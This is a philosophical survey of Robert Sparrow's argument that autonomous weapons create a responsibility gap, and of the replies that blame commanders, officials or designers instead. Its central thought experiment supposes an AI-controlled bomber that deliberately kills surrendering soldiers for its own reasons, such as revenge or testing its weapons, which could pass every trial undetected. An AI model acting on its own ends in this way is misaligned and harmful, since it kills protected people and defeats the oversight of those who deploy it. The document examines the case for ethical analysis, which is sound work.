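# Robert Sparrow's responsibility gap argument against killer robots and its critics

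## Responsibility, autonomous weapons and Matthias's gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about elevators, medical software and robot pets. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that it is wrong to send weapons controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence to war, because it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible when these weapons kill wrongly. Sparrow neither cited Matthias nor used his phrase, but later writers treat the two papers as versions of one problem. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's argument but call it the most important one against killer robots. Some critics reply that commanders, officials or designers remain responsible. Others think that a society can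 accept a gap within limits, or prevent it through design.

Much of the disagreement comes down to what people mean by "autonomous" and "responsible", and both words have several meanings.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system, popularly called a "killer robot", is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Oimann (2023) reports that most writers use some version of this definition in her survey *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems). She also explains that weapons are commonly sorted by the operator's place in the decision "loop". The operator of a remotely piloted drone is in the loop because a person picks each target. The operators of Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, are on the loop because they supervise and can intervene. People are out of the loop when a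 weapon finds and attacks its targets and nobody is in a position to intervene. A homing missile that chases a target its operator has already picked does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the US Department of Defense classes such missiles as semi-autonomous.

Diplomats have arrived at much the same wording. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a United Nations expert group provisionally agreed on a description of a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The description still applies if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The group's chair said in a September 2026 session, which the United Nations transcribed, that a weapon that picks its own objects within a category of targets therefore remains autonomous. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced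 that the 128 states in the talks agreed that month on the basic elements of a definition. The definition is not treaty law, and the next round of talks left open whether any future rules will bind states, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

A weapon does not need to be intelligent to meet this definition. The Northrop Grumman BAT, a munition Sparrow mentions that homes in on enemy tanks by their sound, seems to qualify. Philosophers usually mean more than this by "autonomous", and Sparrow distinguishes three senses of the word. In the weakest sense, a "fire and forget" weapon is autonomous because it works out its own path or pursues its target after launch without immediate human control. He thinks such weapons raise no ethical questions that other long-range weapons do not. In a more demanding sense, an autonomous machine learns from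 experience, so its programmers cannot always predict what it will do. In the fullest sense, an autonomous agent acts, as ordinary adults do, on ends that are its own and that it has in some way chosen by reasoning from its past experience.

A machine can have one of these properties without the others. A munition that compares radar images with a fixed library selects its own targets but does not learn. An elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building learns, but no one thinks it has purposes. So a person can accept that autonomous weapons in the diplomats' sense already exist and still doubt that any machine has ends of its own.

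### The rules of war and the people who answer for them

Just war theory is the moral tradition concerning when war is permissible and how people may wage it. *Jus in bello*, Latin for "justice in war", is the part that governs how a war is fought. Its rule of discrimination requires combatants to distinguish legitimate targets, typically soldiers, from illegitimate ones, typically civilians, and to attack only the legitimate ones. International humanitarian law has the same rule, called distinction. It also has a rule of proportionality, which requires an attacker to weigh the expected damage against the military advantage, and a duty to take precautions.

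The responsibility argument against killer robots is separate from the familiar complaint that they would be bad at telling soldiers from civilians. Even if a robot did this better than most people, the question of who is responsible for its mistakes would remain.

"Answering" for a death can mean several things. Suppose a gunner fires at an ammunition depot, a fuse fails through no fault of hers, and the shell kills a family. She is causally responsible because her firing helped cause the deaths. She is morally responsible only if it is fitting to blame her, or at least to demand that she justify herself. Legal responsibility depends on what the law imposes, which may be punishment or only compensation, and a state can owe compensation for a death that was nobody's fault. A robot can cause a death, but Sparrow is asking about moral and legal responsibility, which Matthias also treats together.

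Governments have a partial legal answer. The GGE on LAWS wrote that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. A court can use these principles to look for someone answerable, but they don't show that the person it finds deserves the blame.

Whether blame is fair usually depends on whether a person could influence the outcome (the control condition) and foresee it (the knowledge condition). Drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, Matthias combines these conditions. He holds that a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. An engineer who programs a weapon to attack civilians meets both conditions, as does an operator who sends one on an unlawful mission. Oimann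 calls these easy cases. In her hard cases, the weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly, and a responsibility gap can arise only in these cases.

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, points out that when a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable care, no sensible person thinks a culprit is missing. A responsibility gap requires both a robust conviction that someone ought to answer for the harm and the absence of anyone who can fairly do so.

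### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines, which depends on who has control. A manufacturer specifies what a device will do, usually in a manual, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault, because candles don't normally explode.

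Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks no one is responsible for this accident, and society bears the loss. He then changes the case so that the vehicle steers itself and stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle chose its route based on data it had gathered on Mars.

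His other cases involve more everyday machines. An adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great financial cost. Its maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum overall, but not predict what the elevator will do on a given morning. An imagined advanced version of Sony's robot pet AIBO learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and it collides with a small child.

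The reasoning behind the cases goes like this:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control some of what it does.
3. For that part of its behaviour, it is unjust to hold the maker or the operator responsible.
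4. Society must therefore either stop using such machines or give up human responsibility for some of the harm they do.

Matthias calls giving up the machines "not a realistic option". He thinks planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can verify. In his view, people will have to find some moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

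Matthias's argument depends mostly on its second step, which he supports with a history of programming in which the programmer gradually loses control. Someone who writes a conventional program sets down every instruction, can inspect the program at any time, and is responsible for its errors. With a symbolic expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, she no longer controls the order in which the program proceeds, but she can still read and correct the facts and rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of a great many connections, so an engineer can feed it test cases and watch the output but cannot look up what it contains or, worse, what it lacks.

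Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces the programmer's control further because the system keeps learning where it is used. What it has learned keeps changing, so even indirect checks are incomplete. The system needs to make errors in order to learn, so its creator has to permit them, and they no longer count as product flaws. Genetic programming breeds candidate programs by variation and selection, which leaves the engineer with code that she did not write. An autonomous agent that moves about the world operates out of its maker's sight, and she may learn of a fault too late to intervene. Matthias mentions the targeting systems of military missiles here, his only direct reference to weapons. Over the course of these developments, the programmer changes from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms", and much of her former control passes to the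 machine's environment.

Some of the techniques support his conclusion better than others. If engineers fix a neural network's connections before delivery, the network is still opaque, but they can test it at length and it will not change afterwards. The claim is most persuasive for machines that go on learning in the field. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states would ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". An army that did this would avoid much of the problem, but its weapons could still be opaque.

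Matthias also answers an obvious objection in a footnote, which is that makers often know how frequently their machines fail. He writes that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their optimal performance, this does not guarantee against errors and so does not help with responsibility. That seems too quick. A commander who knows that three strikes in a hundred will go astray does not know which three, but she knows that she is imposing a risk, and people often answer for the risks they knowingly run. Matthias partly concedes the point when he allows that an elevator company might be responsible for selling a product without properly advertising its dangers. The difficulty is clearer in his remaining example, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, whose designers deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. They foresaw that kind of error, and if anything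 excuses them, it is that the risk was worth taking.

### Four kinds of responsibility

So far "responsibility" has mostly meant liability to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has conflated several kinds of responsibility gap, and they distinguish four.

People are culpable, or blameworthy, when they are open to blame for wrongdoing because of their intention, knowledge or control. An officer who knowingly orders a strike on a hospital is culpable. Moral accountability is the duty, in some circumstances, to explain one's reasons and actions to others. A drone pilot fails in this duty if she cannot tell a fellow officer why she fired, because she knows only that the software marked a vehicle as hostile. Public accountability is the same duty when someone who holds public office owes the explanation to a public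 forum. For example, a defence minister may owe a parliamentary committee an explanation of a strike but be unable to give one because the contractor will not disclose how the targeting system works.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote certain shared goals and values, which includes preventing harm. For this type, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a military example themselves. Soldiers with a new AI-based weapon may know that they must use it lawfully but still use it unlawfully because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

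They observe that Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with culpability. It would be safer to say that Sparrow is mainly concerned with it, since he also holds that grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died. But an explanation would not satisfy him without a person to hold responsible. Da Silva has a related doubt about treating all four gaps as one problem, because rules that make AI systems easier to explain might improve public accountability without narrowing the gap in culpability.

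### How Sparrow's gap differs

Matthias and Sparrow both describe situations in which there is no one to blame, but they trace the problem to different sources. For Matthias, as Simpson and Müller explain, the gap appears when a system adapts to its environment and so becomes hard to predict. Sparrow's gap is "more specific", because it depends on a machine that acts for reasons and chooses its own ends. Sparrow holds that if an agent is autonomous in that way, its actions are its own and no one else can be responsible for them.

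Unpredictability would not be enough for him. Artillery shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who ordered the fire remains responsible, because she accepted that risk when she gave the order. If a robot's autonomy amounted to no more than this, she could answer for the robot as she does for the shell. Besides, people generally expect "smart" weapons to be more reliable than dumb ones, which would make little sense if autonomy were simply a limit on prediction. (He does lean on unpredictability when he discusses programmers, who could "neither control nor predict" what a learning weapon does.)

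It is less clear what it means for a machine to have reasons. Sparrow puts its "desires", "beliefs" and "values" in quotation marks, and explains in a note that he is describing how an observer would interpret the machine, which might contain only a complex calculation. One can fairly ask why the people who built or launched the weapon should be relieved of responsibility merely because an observer finds it natural to call the result of a calculation a motive. Sparrow leaves the nature of machine autonomy open. He expects even very advanced systems to fall in a grey area between mere devices and full moral agents. Simpson and Müller therefore call his version the near-autonomy gap, in which the agent is too independent for others to be held responsible for it, but not developed enough to be held responsible itself.

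Matthias's gap depends on whether people can predict what a machine will do, while Sparrow's depends on whose decision the killing was. If a weapon with no aims of any kind learned in the field to mistake school buses for troop carriers, and no test had revealed the error, Matthias's argument would apply and Sparrow's would not. If a weapon pursued its own ends so steadily that its officers could forecast nearly everything it would do, Matthias would have little to object to, but Sparrow would still deny that the officers were responsible for the targets it chose. Better testing could therefore shrink Matthias's gap but not Sparrow's.

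## Sparrow's argument that no one could be held responsible

Sparrow builds his argument around an imagined war crime. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who pose no threat, have laid down their weapons and have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge at once.

Sparrow stipulates that nothing went wrong with the aircraft's targeting or its orders. It bombed the men with full knowledge of the situation and for reasons. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or the aircraft wanted to frighten other soldiers who were watching, to try out its weapons, or to avenge robot "comrades" that the enemy had destroyed. If the aircraft had mistaken the column for an attacking force, the case would resemble that of the stray artillery shell. But this bombing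 was deliberate, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try for it.

He adds in a note that the story is not far-fetched, since an army might well program a weapon to preserve its own forces, attack enemy morale and gather data on new munitions. These goals make the case more believable. But designers who gave a weapon the goal of attacking morale, with no firm rule against killing people who surrender, look careless, and Sparrow accepts that careless designers are to blame. His argument requires a case in which the designers took proper care and the weapon bombed the column anyway.

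### The argument step by step

Sparrow does not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if there is typically no one whom it is just to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A weapon controlled by a sufficiently sophisticated artificial intelligence would choose its own targets, for ends of its own.
3. It would be unjust to hold the designers responsible for those choices, unless they had been negligent.
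4. It would be unjust to hold the commanding officer responsible for them.
5. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because no one could punish it.
6. There is no one else to hold responsible.
7. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow does not state the sixth premise. He considers whether the designers, the officer or the machine could be responsible, but not the officials who bought the weapon or approved its use. Some of his critics use this omission against him. The second premise describes weapons that no army had in 2007, so the argument does not apply to existing autonomous weapons, which Sparrow treats like any other long-range weapon.

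### Why someone must answer for deaths in war

Sparrow's main reason for the first premise is respect. He thinks that if no one accepts responsibility for the decision to kill an enemy soldier, the killers treat the soldier "like vermin", as something they may exterminate without moral regard. He cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose essay "War and Massacre" (1972) concerns how people may treat one another even in war. He also thinks that a dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. And if no one can identify the people responsible for war crimes, no one can prosecute them, with disastrous effects on how armies fight.

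These considerations do not all support the same requirement. To deter war crimes, the law could make officers liable for whatever their weapons did, whether or not the officers deserved it. An investigator with access to the aircraft's records might be able to tell the relatives why it dropped the bombs. Only the appeal to respect clearly requires that a person really be responsible, so the premise depends mostly on that appeal.

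Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes no one is to blame for a death. He regards these cases as regrettable failures to live up to the principles of just war, but he does not think they make a weapon immoral. He objects to weapons that by their nature *typically* leave no one responsible, such as anti-personnel mines. People usually object that mines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but Sparrow thinks mines are also wrong partly because no one takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

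Sparrow holds that someone must be responsible for each death in war, including lawful killings. An autonomous bomber that attacked only legitimate targets would still violate this requirement if it chose those targets itself. So showing that robots rarely commit war crimes would not be enough to answer his argument.

### The designers and the commanding officer

If a manufacturer warns the army that its weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets and the army uses it anyway, Sparrow thinks the army takes over the responsibility. This excuses the designers only by shifting the blame to the army. He puts more weight on the fact that a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The more autonomous the machine, the more it can do this. Blaming the programmers, he argues, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after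 leaving their care. The comparison is generous to the programmers because, unlike parents, they set goals in advance and can test many copies of the machine before releasing it.

Armies preferred to say that the officer who orders a weapon into action accepts the risk that it will go wrong. Sparrow agrees about weapons like artillery. But an autonomous weapon makes a further choice after the officer gives her order. Her order influences that choice but doesn't determine it, so she may be punished for a decision she did not control. This risk grows with the weapon's autonomy, and Sparrow thinks that at some point it is no longer fair to hold her responsible.

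He does not say where that point lies. He also admits that the sense in which the machine "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious", because explaining it would take a theory of free will. An officer's order does not fully determine where a shell lands either, since wind affects its path. Sparrow's reason for excusing the officer must therefore be that a decision, rather than the wind, came between her order and the deaths. Someone who doubts that software makes decisions in the relevant sense has no reason yet to excuse her.

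### Punishing a machine

Sparrow rules out the machine as the responsible party because he thinks that holding someone morally responsible means regarding her as a proper object of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. A murderer who escapes abroad is still guilty even though the police cannot reach him, because punishing him would be appropriate. But Sparrow thinks it makes no sense to call something guilty if people cannot even imagine punishing it.

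Sparrow does try to imagine punishing a robot. An army could dock its pay if it earned wages, restrain it physically or through its programming, send shocks through the sensors that register damage, or destroy it. Sparrow denies that any of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moves people as human suffering does. A victim's family would not be satisfied to hear that the robot had friction in its gears or could not play chess online. He argues that if people had really punished a robot and later discovered that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, they would think they had seriously wronged the robot and owed it recompense.

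A robot that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death. Armies want robots so that they can fight without losing soldiers, and using such robots would defeat that purpose. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet the conditions, but his argument requires only that none will in the foreseeable future.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disagrees, arguing that a robot that cannot suffer can still deserve blame, and that an army could send such robots to war without risking anyone who matters morally. The robots it describes feel no pain and have moral abilities only within their military work. They also have "machine guilt", an internal state, triggered by human criticism, that represents an act as wrong, registers how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot reassess the actions open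 to it. The essay holds that an agent deserves blame when the functions of blame, such as marking an act as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it, are appropriately directed at that agent. A robot with machine guilt would meet this condition. The essay concedes that punishment in the strict sense requires harm, so it uses "punishment*" to mean destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation.

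Sparrow's own notes partly support this reply. He writes that retribution seems to require offenders to suffer, and that deterrence suggests this too, but that they may not need to suffer if punishment aims to educate or rehabilitate them. Someone who thinks punishment has that aim has little reason to exempt a robot that learns from criticism.

Machine guilt is much less convincing as guilt. The Gradient describes the human version as "subjectively caring about having done wrong", and the robot need not care about anything or even be conscious. The essay also allows that engineers could skip the punishment and just tell the robot it had done wrong, after which it would correct itself. This looks a lot like maintenance, and it is hard to see why the relatives of the dead soldiers should accept it as justice.

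The essay also cites a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven objects to win. The experimenters made sure that everyone found more, but Robovie insisted that each player had found only five. Afterwards, 65% of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, whereas none held a vending machine accountable. So people may well want to blame robots, but this does not show that robots deserve blame, and in this case the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie.

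### Child soldiers and the closing dilemma

Sparrow argues that the weapon is too autonomous for the officer to be responsible for what it does, but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. These claims can seem inconsistent, but he uses the example of child soldiers to explain how both could be true.

Children make decisions and act on them, and they are far more autonomous than any robot that existed when Sparrow wrote. But they do not fully understand the moral significance of what they do, so it is inappropriate to punish them, and the adults who send them into battle do not control them. Sparrow thinks this is one of the wrongs of using child soldiers, though far from the only one. It does not depend on children being unreliable. A child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child might still kill someone else,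 and Sparrow thinks this possibility comes with any capacity for autonomous action.

He goes on to describe a range of cases. Things at the bottom, such as artillery shells, have little or no autonomy, and if anyone is responsible for what they do, it is the person who put them in position. At the top are agents who are responsible for their own actions, whom others can punish, and who have moral claims on others in return. Children are somewhere in between, and the boundaries of this middle zone are fuzzy. Sparrow says that in practice people try to eliminate the zone by treating everyone in it as though they belonged above or below it, which does not always work for children. He finds it easy to imagine machines entering the zone and difficult to imagine them leaving it at the top. (Critics question the comparison, since it is natural to blame a warlord more, rather than less, for sending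 children to fight.)

An army could still announce that the commanding officer will answer for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow thinks this is the only way to ensure that someone is answerable to the enemy, but it means courts will sometimes punish officers for things they could not control. He therefore concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. This conclusion is more modest than the claim that no one could possibly be responsible. One could reply that an army does not wrong an officer who knew the terms when she took command.

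### Why human approval might not last

Armies could avoid the dilemma by having a person approve every attack. Sparrow wrote to the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, which planned a largely robotic force, and Colonel William R. Johnson quickly insisted that this would happen. Sparrow agrees that human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he does not expect armies to keep requiring it.

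One reason to build autonomous weapons is speed, especially in air combat, where there may come to be less time for a decision than a human needs. An enemy could also disable an entire robot force by cutting the communications between the weapons and their operators. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, the others have a powerful incentive to build them too. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow adds that submarines have to stop communicating before and during combat, which effectively rules out a major role for remotely operated ones.

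The war in Ukraine supports part of Sparrow's argument. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he describes Ukrainian drones that chase a person or a tank after an operator has picked the target, because jamming can make it impossible to keep a human in the loop. He was unconvinced by reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer, pointing out that someone had decided to attack gas tanks and had launched the drone towards a particular service station. He nevertheless expects armies to hand more and more targeting decisions to machines unless people act together to stop them.

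Sparrow thinks a version of the problem would remain even if a person always pulled the trigger. His example is a system that interprets a fighter's radar data and labels other aircraft as friend or foe on the pilot's display. If the system is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it is unclear whether she is responsible. This case seems closer to Matthias's problem than to the bombing of the surrendering soldiers, because the pilot decides to kill without knowing that the aircraft is friendly.

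### Whether a machine's autonomy excuses everyone else

Sparrow's case for excusing the designers and the officer relies on his claim that no one else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does. In note 26 he calls this an oversimplification, because other people may be responsible for the circumstances in which an agent acts, or for assisting it, and so may share some responsibility for the outcome. But he maintains that autonomous agents are still "in some sense" authors of their own actions, and that this prevents others from being responsible for those actions.

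The concession is important, even though it appears in a note. If a man hires an assassin, both are responsible for the death, even though the assassin freely chose to kill. An agent's autonomy therefore does not excuse the people who set it to work, and an officer who sends out an autonomous bomber is responsible for at least that decision.

Sparrow could reply that the officer is responsible for sending the bomber, but that no one is responsible for the decision to kill these particular men. When a man hires an assassin, the assassin bears part of the responsibility. A robot in the middle zone cannot, so that part is missing. This seems to me the best way to defend Sparrow, but it leaves a smaller gap than his conclusion suggests. The relatives would have someone to blame for knowingly taking the risk, and perhaps someone to prosecute. The first premise would have to go further and require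 a person who is responsible for the choice of victims itself.

### Robots and respect

In 2016 Sparrow developed an objection that does not depend on a responsibility gap. He now counts a weapon as autonomous if it can identify and choose among possible targets without human oversight, and if some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why, even when it is working perfectly. A machine could meet this definition without having ends of its own. Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have acknowledged, at least in narrowly restricted settings. But he thinks many people see something wrong with robots killing people even when it is clear who is responsible, and he tries to explain why.

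His explanation again draws on Nagel, who held that whatever a person intentionally does to someone else, even in war, should express an attitude toward that individual and not just toward the situation. For Sparrow, this means at least acknowledging what makes the enemy a legitimate target. He argues that an autonomous weapon prevents this because, in a fundamental sense, no one decides whether the target lives or dies.

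The strongest form of the argument works only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is just the means by which an officer kills, Sparrow thinks the objection depends on convention, since what people express by how they treat an enemy is partly a matter of custom, as with the treatment of dead bodies. He concedes that this is a weaker foundation than critics of the weapons have sometimes claimed, but he thinks it is enough to justify a ban. The 2007 argument had no such fallback, because if the bomber was only the officer's means of killing, she was responsible and there was no gap. In an interview with Ethics & International Affairs, Sparrow described autonomous targeting in the first way, saying that the weapon, not its user, in some sense determines who is killed.

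A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), denies that using autonomous weapons differs from using accepted ones in the respect it shows. Artillery makes this a serious objection, because an officer who shells a wood full of enemy soldiers does not decide which of them will die, and most people do not think that makes the shelling wrong. The reply also argues that if an army may send soldiers on a mission, and could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending robots, then sending the robots is consistent with respect. This argument is less effective against Sparrow, because his complaint concerns the enemy combatants whom the robots kill.

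Sparrow has since returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited: From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations*. The essay appears to belong to a series that Ethics & International Affairs (2026) commissioned for its fortieth volume, in which contributors look back at their highly cited articles. In the Jacobin interview, he still places weapons on a scale. He finds it "hard to get too worried" about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and easier to see something wrong when a system like Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, chooses the targets.

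## Replies that hold commanders, officials and designers responsible

Several critics think the responsible person Sparrow could not find is among those who decide to build an autonomous weapon, approve it and send it into battle. But a general can be to blame for sending out a dangerous weapon without being to blame for each death it causes, and the critics differ on how far responsibility extends.

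### The military hierarchy

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) describes the military hierarchy as a system that distributes responsibility among decision-makers at different levels and constrains autonomy. He argues that if an autonomous weapon works as an agent within this system, its creators and its military and civilian superiors can be responsible for what it does.

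This reply also considers officials whom Sparrow leaves out. In his example of a bomber that attacks surrendering soldiers, a ministry might have bought the bomber without testing how it reacts to a white flag. A general might have authorised it for a sector where she expected mass surrenders, and an engineer might have ranked damage to enemy morale too high among its goals. Oimann points out in her survey that responsibility does not come in a fixed amount, so involving more people need not reduce anyone's share.

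However, responsibility can be shared across a hierarchy only if somebody in it is responsible. If the ministry tested the bomber thoroughly, the general chose the sector with care and the engineers set sensible goals, they all have an excuse, however many people the critic includes. Oimann also objects to critics who point to the developers. Those who believe in the gap ask who is responsible for the weapon's *use*, and a manufacturer's duty to make a rifle safe does not replace the soldier's responsibility for whom he shoots. She accepts that autonomous weapons blur this distinction, because developers now make some targeting decisions in advance. But a critic still has to explain how the developers are responsible for the bombing as well as for the design.

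### Child soldiers and learner drivers

Simpson and Müller think Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers counts against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, which operated in northern Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted and armed children over some 25 years. Simpson and Müller hold that Joseph Kony, the group's leader, and the adult lieutenants who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings these children carried out. The children had some autonomy, but that does not excuse the adults who armed them and led them into operations where unjust killings were likely.

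Kony wanted unjust killings, but most commanders do not, so Simpson and Müller add a more ordinary example. Someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and fails to accompany her is negligent and responsible for what happens, even if she can nearly drive. Simpson and Müller conclude that senior officers and politicians who send out a nearly autonomous robot are likewise responsible for its unjust killings.

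Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, abducted and killed the toddler James Bulger while his mother was briefly distracted. An English court convicted both boys of murder, but Simpson and Müller hold that no one was fully *morally* responsible, assuming the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen what their sons would do.

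The parents, unlike Kony, did not arm their sons or send them anywhere, and they had no reason to expect a killing. An officer who launches an autonomous bomber, like Kony, arms it and sends it out to kill. Whether she could expect an *unjust* killing depends on what she knows about the bomber. If she knows that it handles surrenders badly, she is as negligent as the owner of the car, and there is no responsibility gap. If years of testing have revealed no such problem to her, she is more like the parents.

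The driving example has a further difficulty. Once the learner passes her test, she is responsible for her own driving, so her instructor can let her drive alone without creating a responsibility gap. A robot could also pass a demanding test, and an officer who relied on the result would not be negligent, but passing would not make the robot responsible for anything. Negligence explains who is to blame when an army uses an unfit weapon, but it helps little in assigning blame when the weapon has proved fit.

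### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers an argument that does not need negligence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, and then tries to show that the commander has it. On his definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

1. if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
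2. if she did not give the order, the outcome would occur in none of them.

The definition requires more than that an officer's order makes the outcome more likely. An officer who tells a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time meets it. Suppose instead that she orders the weapon to patrol a large region, out of contact, and to attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular column. In some similar situations it would have attacked a different target or none at all, so she does not control whether it bombs that column. Himmelreich concedes this much to Sparrow.

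He argues that she still controls a more general outcome, which he calls probabilistic, in which the weapon is deployed and bombs either some target or none. Without her order, there would have been no risk of a bombing. If she could have chosen not to deploy the weapon, she controls that risk, and this control is part of what makes her responsible.

Himmelreich sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

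- The commander does not control this particular bombing.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for this particular bombing.

Some philosophers reject the first claim by defining control less strictly. Others reject the second. They may hold that luck affects what people are responsible for, or that responsibility can derive from an earlier choice, as when a drunk driver can no longer control the car but could have refused the drink. Himmelreich rejects the third claim, so his commander is, strictly speaking, responsible for taking the risk that something like the bombing of the surrendering soldiers would happen, not for the bombing itself.

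To make this easier to accept, Himmelreich imagines a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, but he is obviously responsible. Himmelreich thinks people can still call the killer responsible for the first captive's death, as long as they trace that responsibility to his control over whether one of the two would die.

But the killer knows that someone will die, while the commander knows only that her weapon might kill someone it should not. She also has less control. Any deployed weapon bombs either some target or none, so she controls hardly more than the deployment itself, and Sparrow never denied that she controls that.

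Himmelreich's other example is closer to the military commander's position. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. Everyone knows the attempt is risky, and it fails, killing the climber and one of the rangers. Himmelreich thinks the rescue commander has to answer for the decision and may even have to apologise, but she is not necessarily blameworthy. That depends partly on her evidence, and she is to blame if she was negligent or reckless. He uses "responsible" in the wider sense of having to answer for a decision, and leaves open when a military commander would also be blameworthy.

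The drone in Himmelreich's main case mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, which he calls an error of belief. The deliberate bombing in Sparrow's story would be an error of intent. Himmelreich argues that the difference does not matter, because the commander took a risk either way and everyone knows that weapons go wrong. This is convincing about control but less convincing about the knowledge condition. Testers can count how often a sensor misses a white flag and tell the commander, but a weapon that might one day bomb prisoners to avenge its "comrades" could pass every trial without showing any sign of it.

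He also assumes that no two commanders have overlapping authority. If either of two officers could have launched the bomber, his definition does not show that either controlled the risk, since the other might have launched it anyway. Commanders often share authority this way, and Schulzke's reply depends on it.

### When the weapon has an excellent record

Suppose the bomber had flown ten thousand missions, recognised every surrender and broken the rules of war less often than human pilots. Its commander studies the record and sends the bomber out, and it bombs the surrendering column for reasons nobody anticipated. She owes investigators an explanation, and perhaps owes one to the dead men's families. But she has a good explanation, because sending human pilots would have carried a greater risk of the same crime, and it is hard to say what she did wrong.

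The commander is excused partly because she had a good reason to take the risk, not merely because the disaster was unlikely. A man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger, using a gun with ten thousand chambers and one bullet, is to blame if the stranger dies, because he had no good reason to impose even that small risk.

Blame for a deployment can amount to blame for the killing. An officer who recklessly sends out a weapon she knows to be unsafe is rightly blamed for the deaths, not only for taking a risk. But if the deployment was justified, the officer is not to blame for the deaths, and there is no human pilot to try for the crime. As a weapon's record improves, it therefore becomes harder to find anyone to blame for the rare atrocity it commits.

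### The soldier's share

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that people are responsible for releasing a robot and also bear the share of responsibility that would have belonged to the soldier it replaces, because an autonomous weapon without moral understanding is a sophisticated tool.

Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and several others left their posts and raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but the army had kept him on duty. Schieman holds that Green's superiors were culpable for leaving him in a position to kill, and compares Green's indifference to moral distinctions with that of a capable but "morally obtuse" machine.

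The case shows that commanders can be to blame for putting weapons in the wrong hands. But Green's superiors had clear warnings, which the commander of a well-tested bomber would lack. Schieman also says that the blame Green deserves is more or less independent of the blame his superiors deserve. If so, replacing Green with a machine leaves his superiors' blame unchanged and does not show that they take on his.

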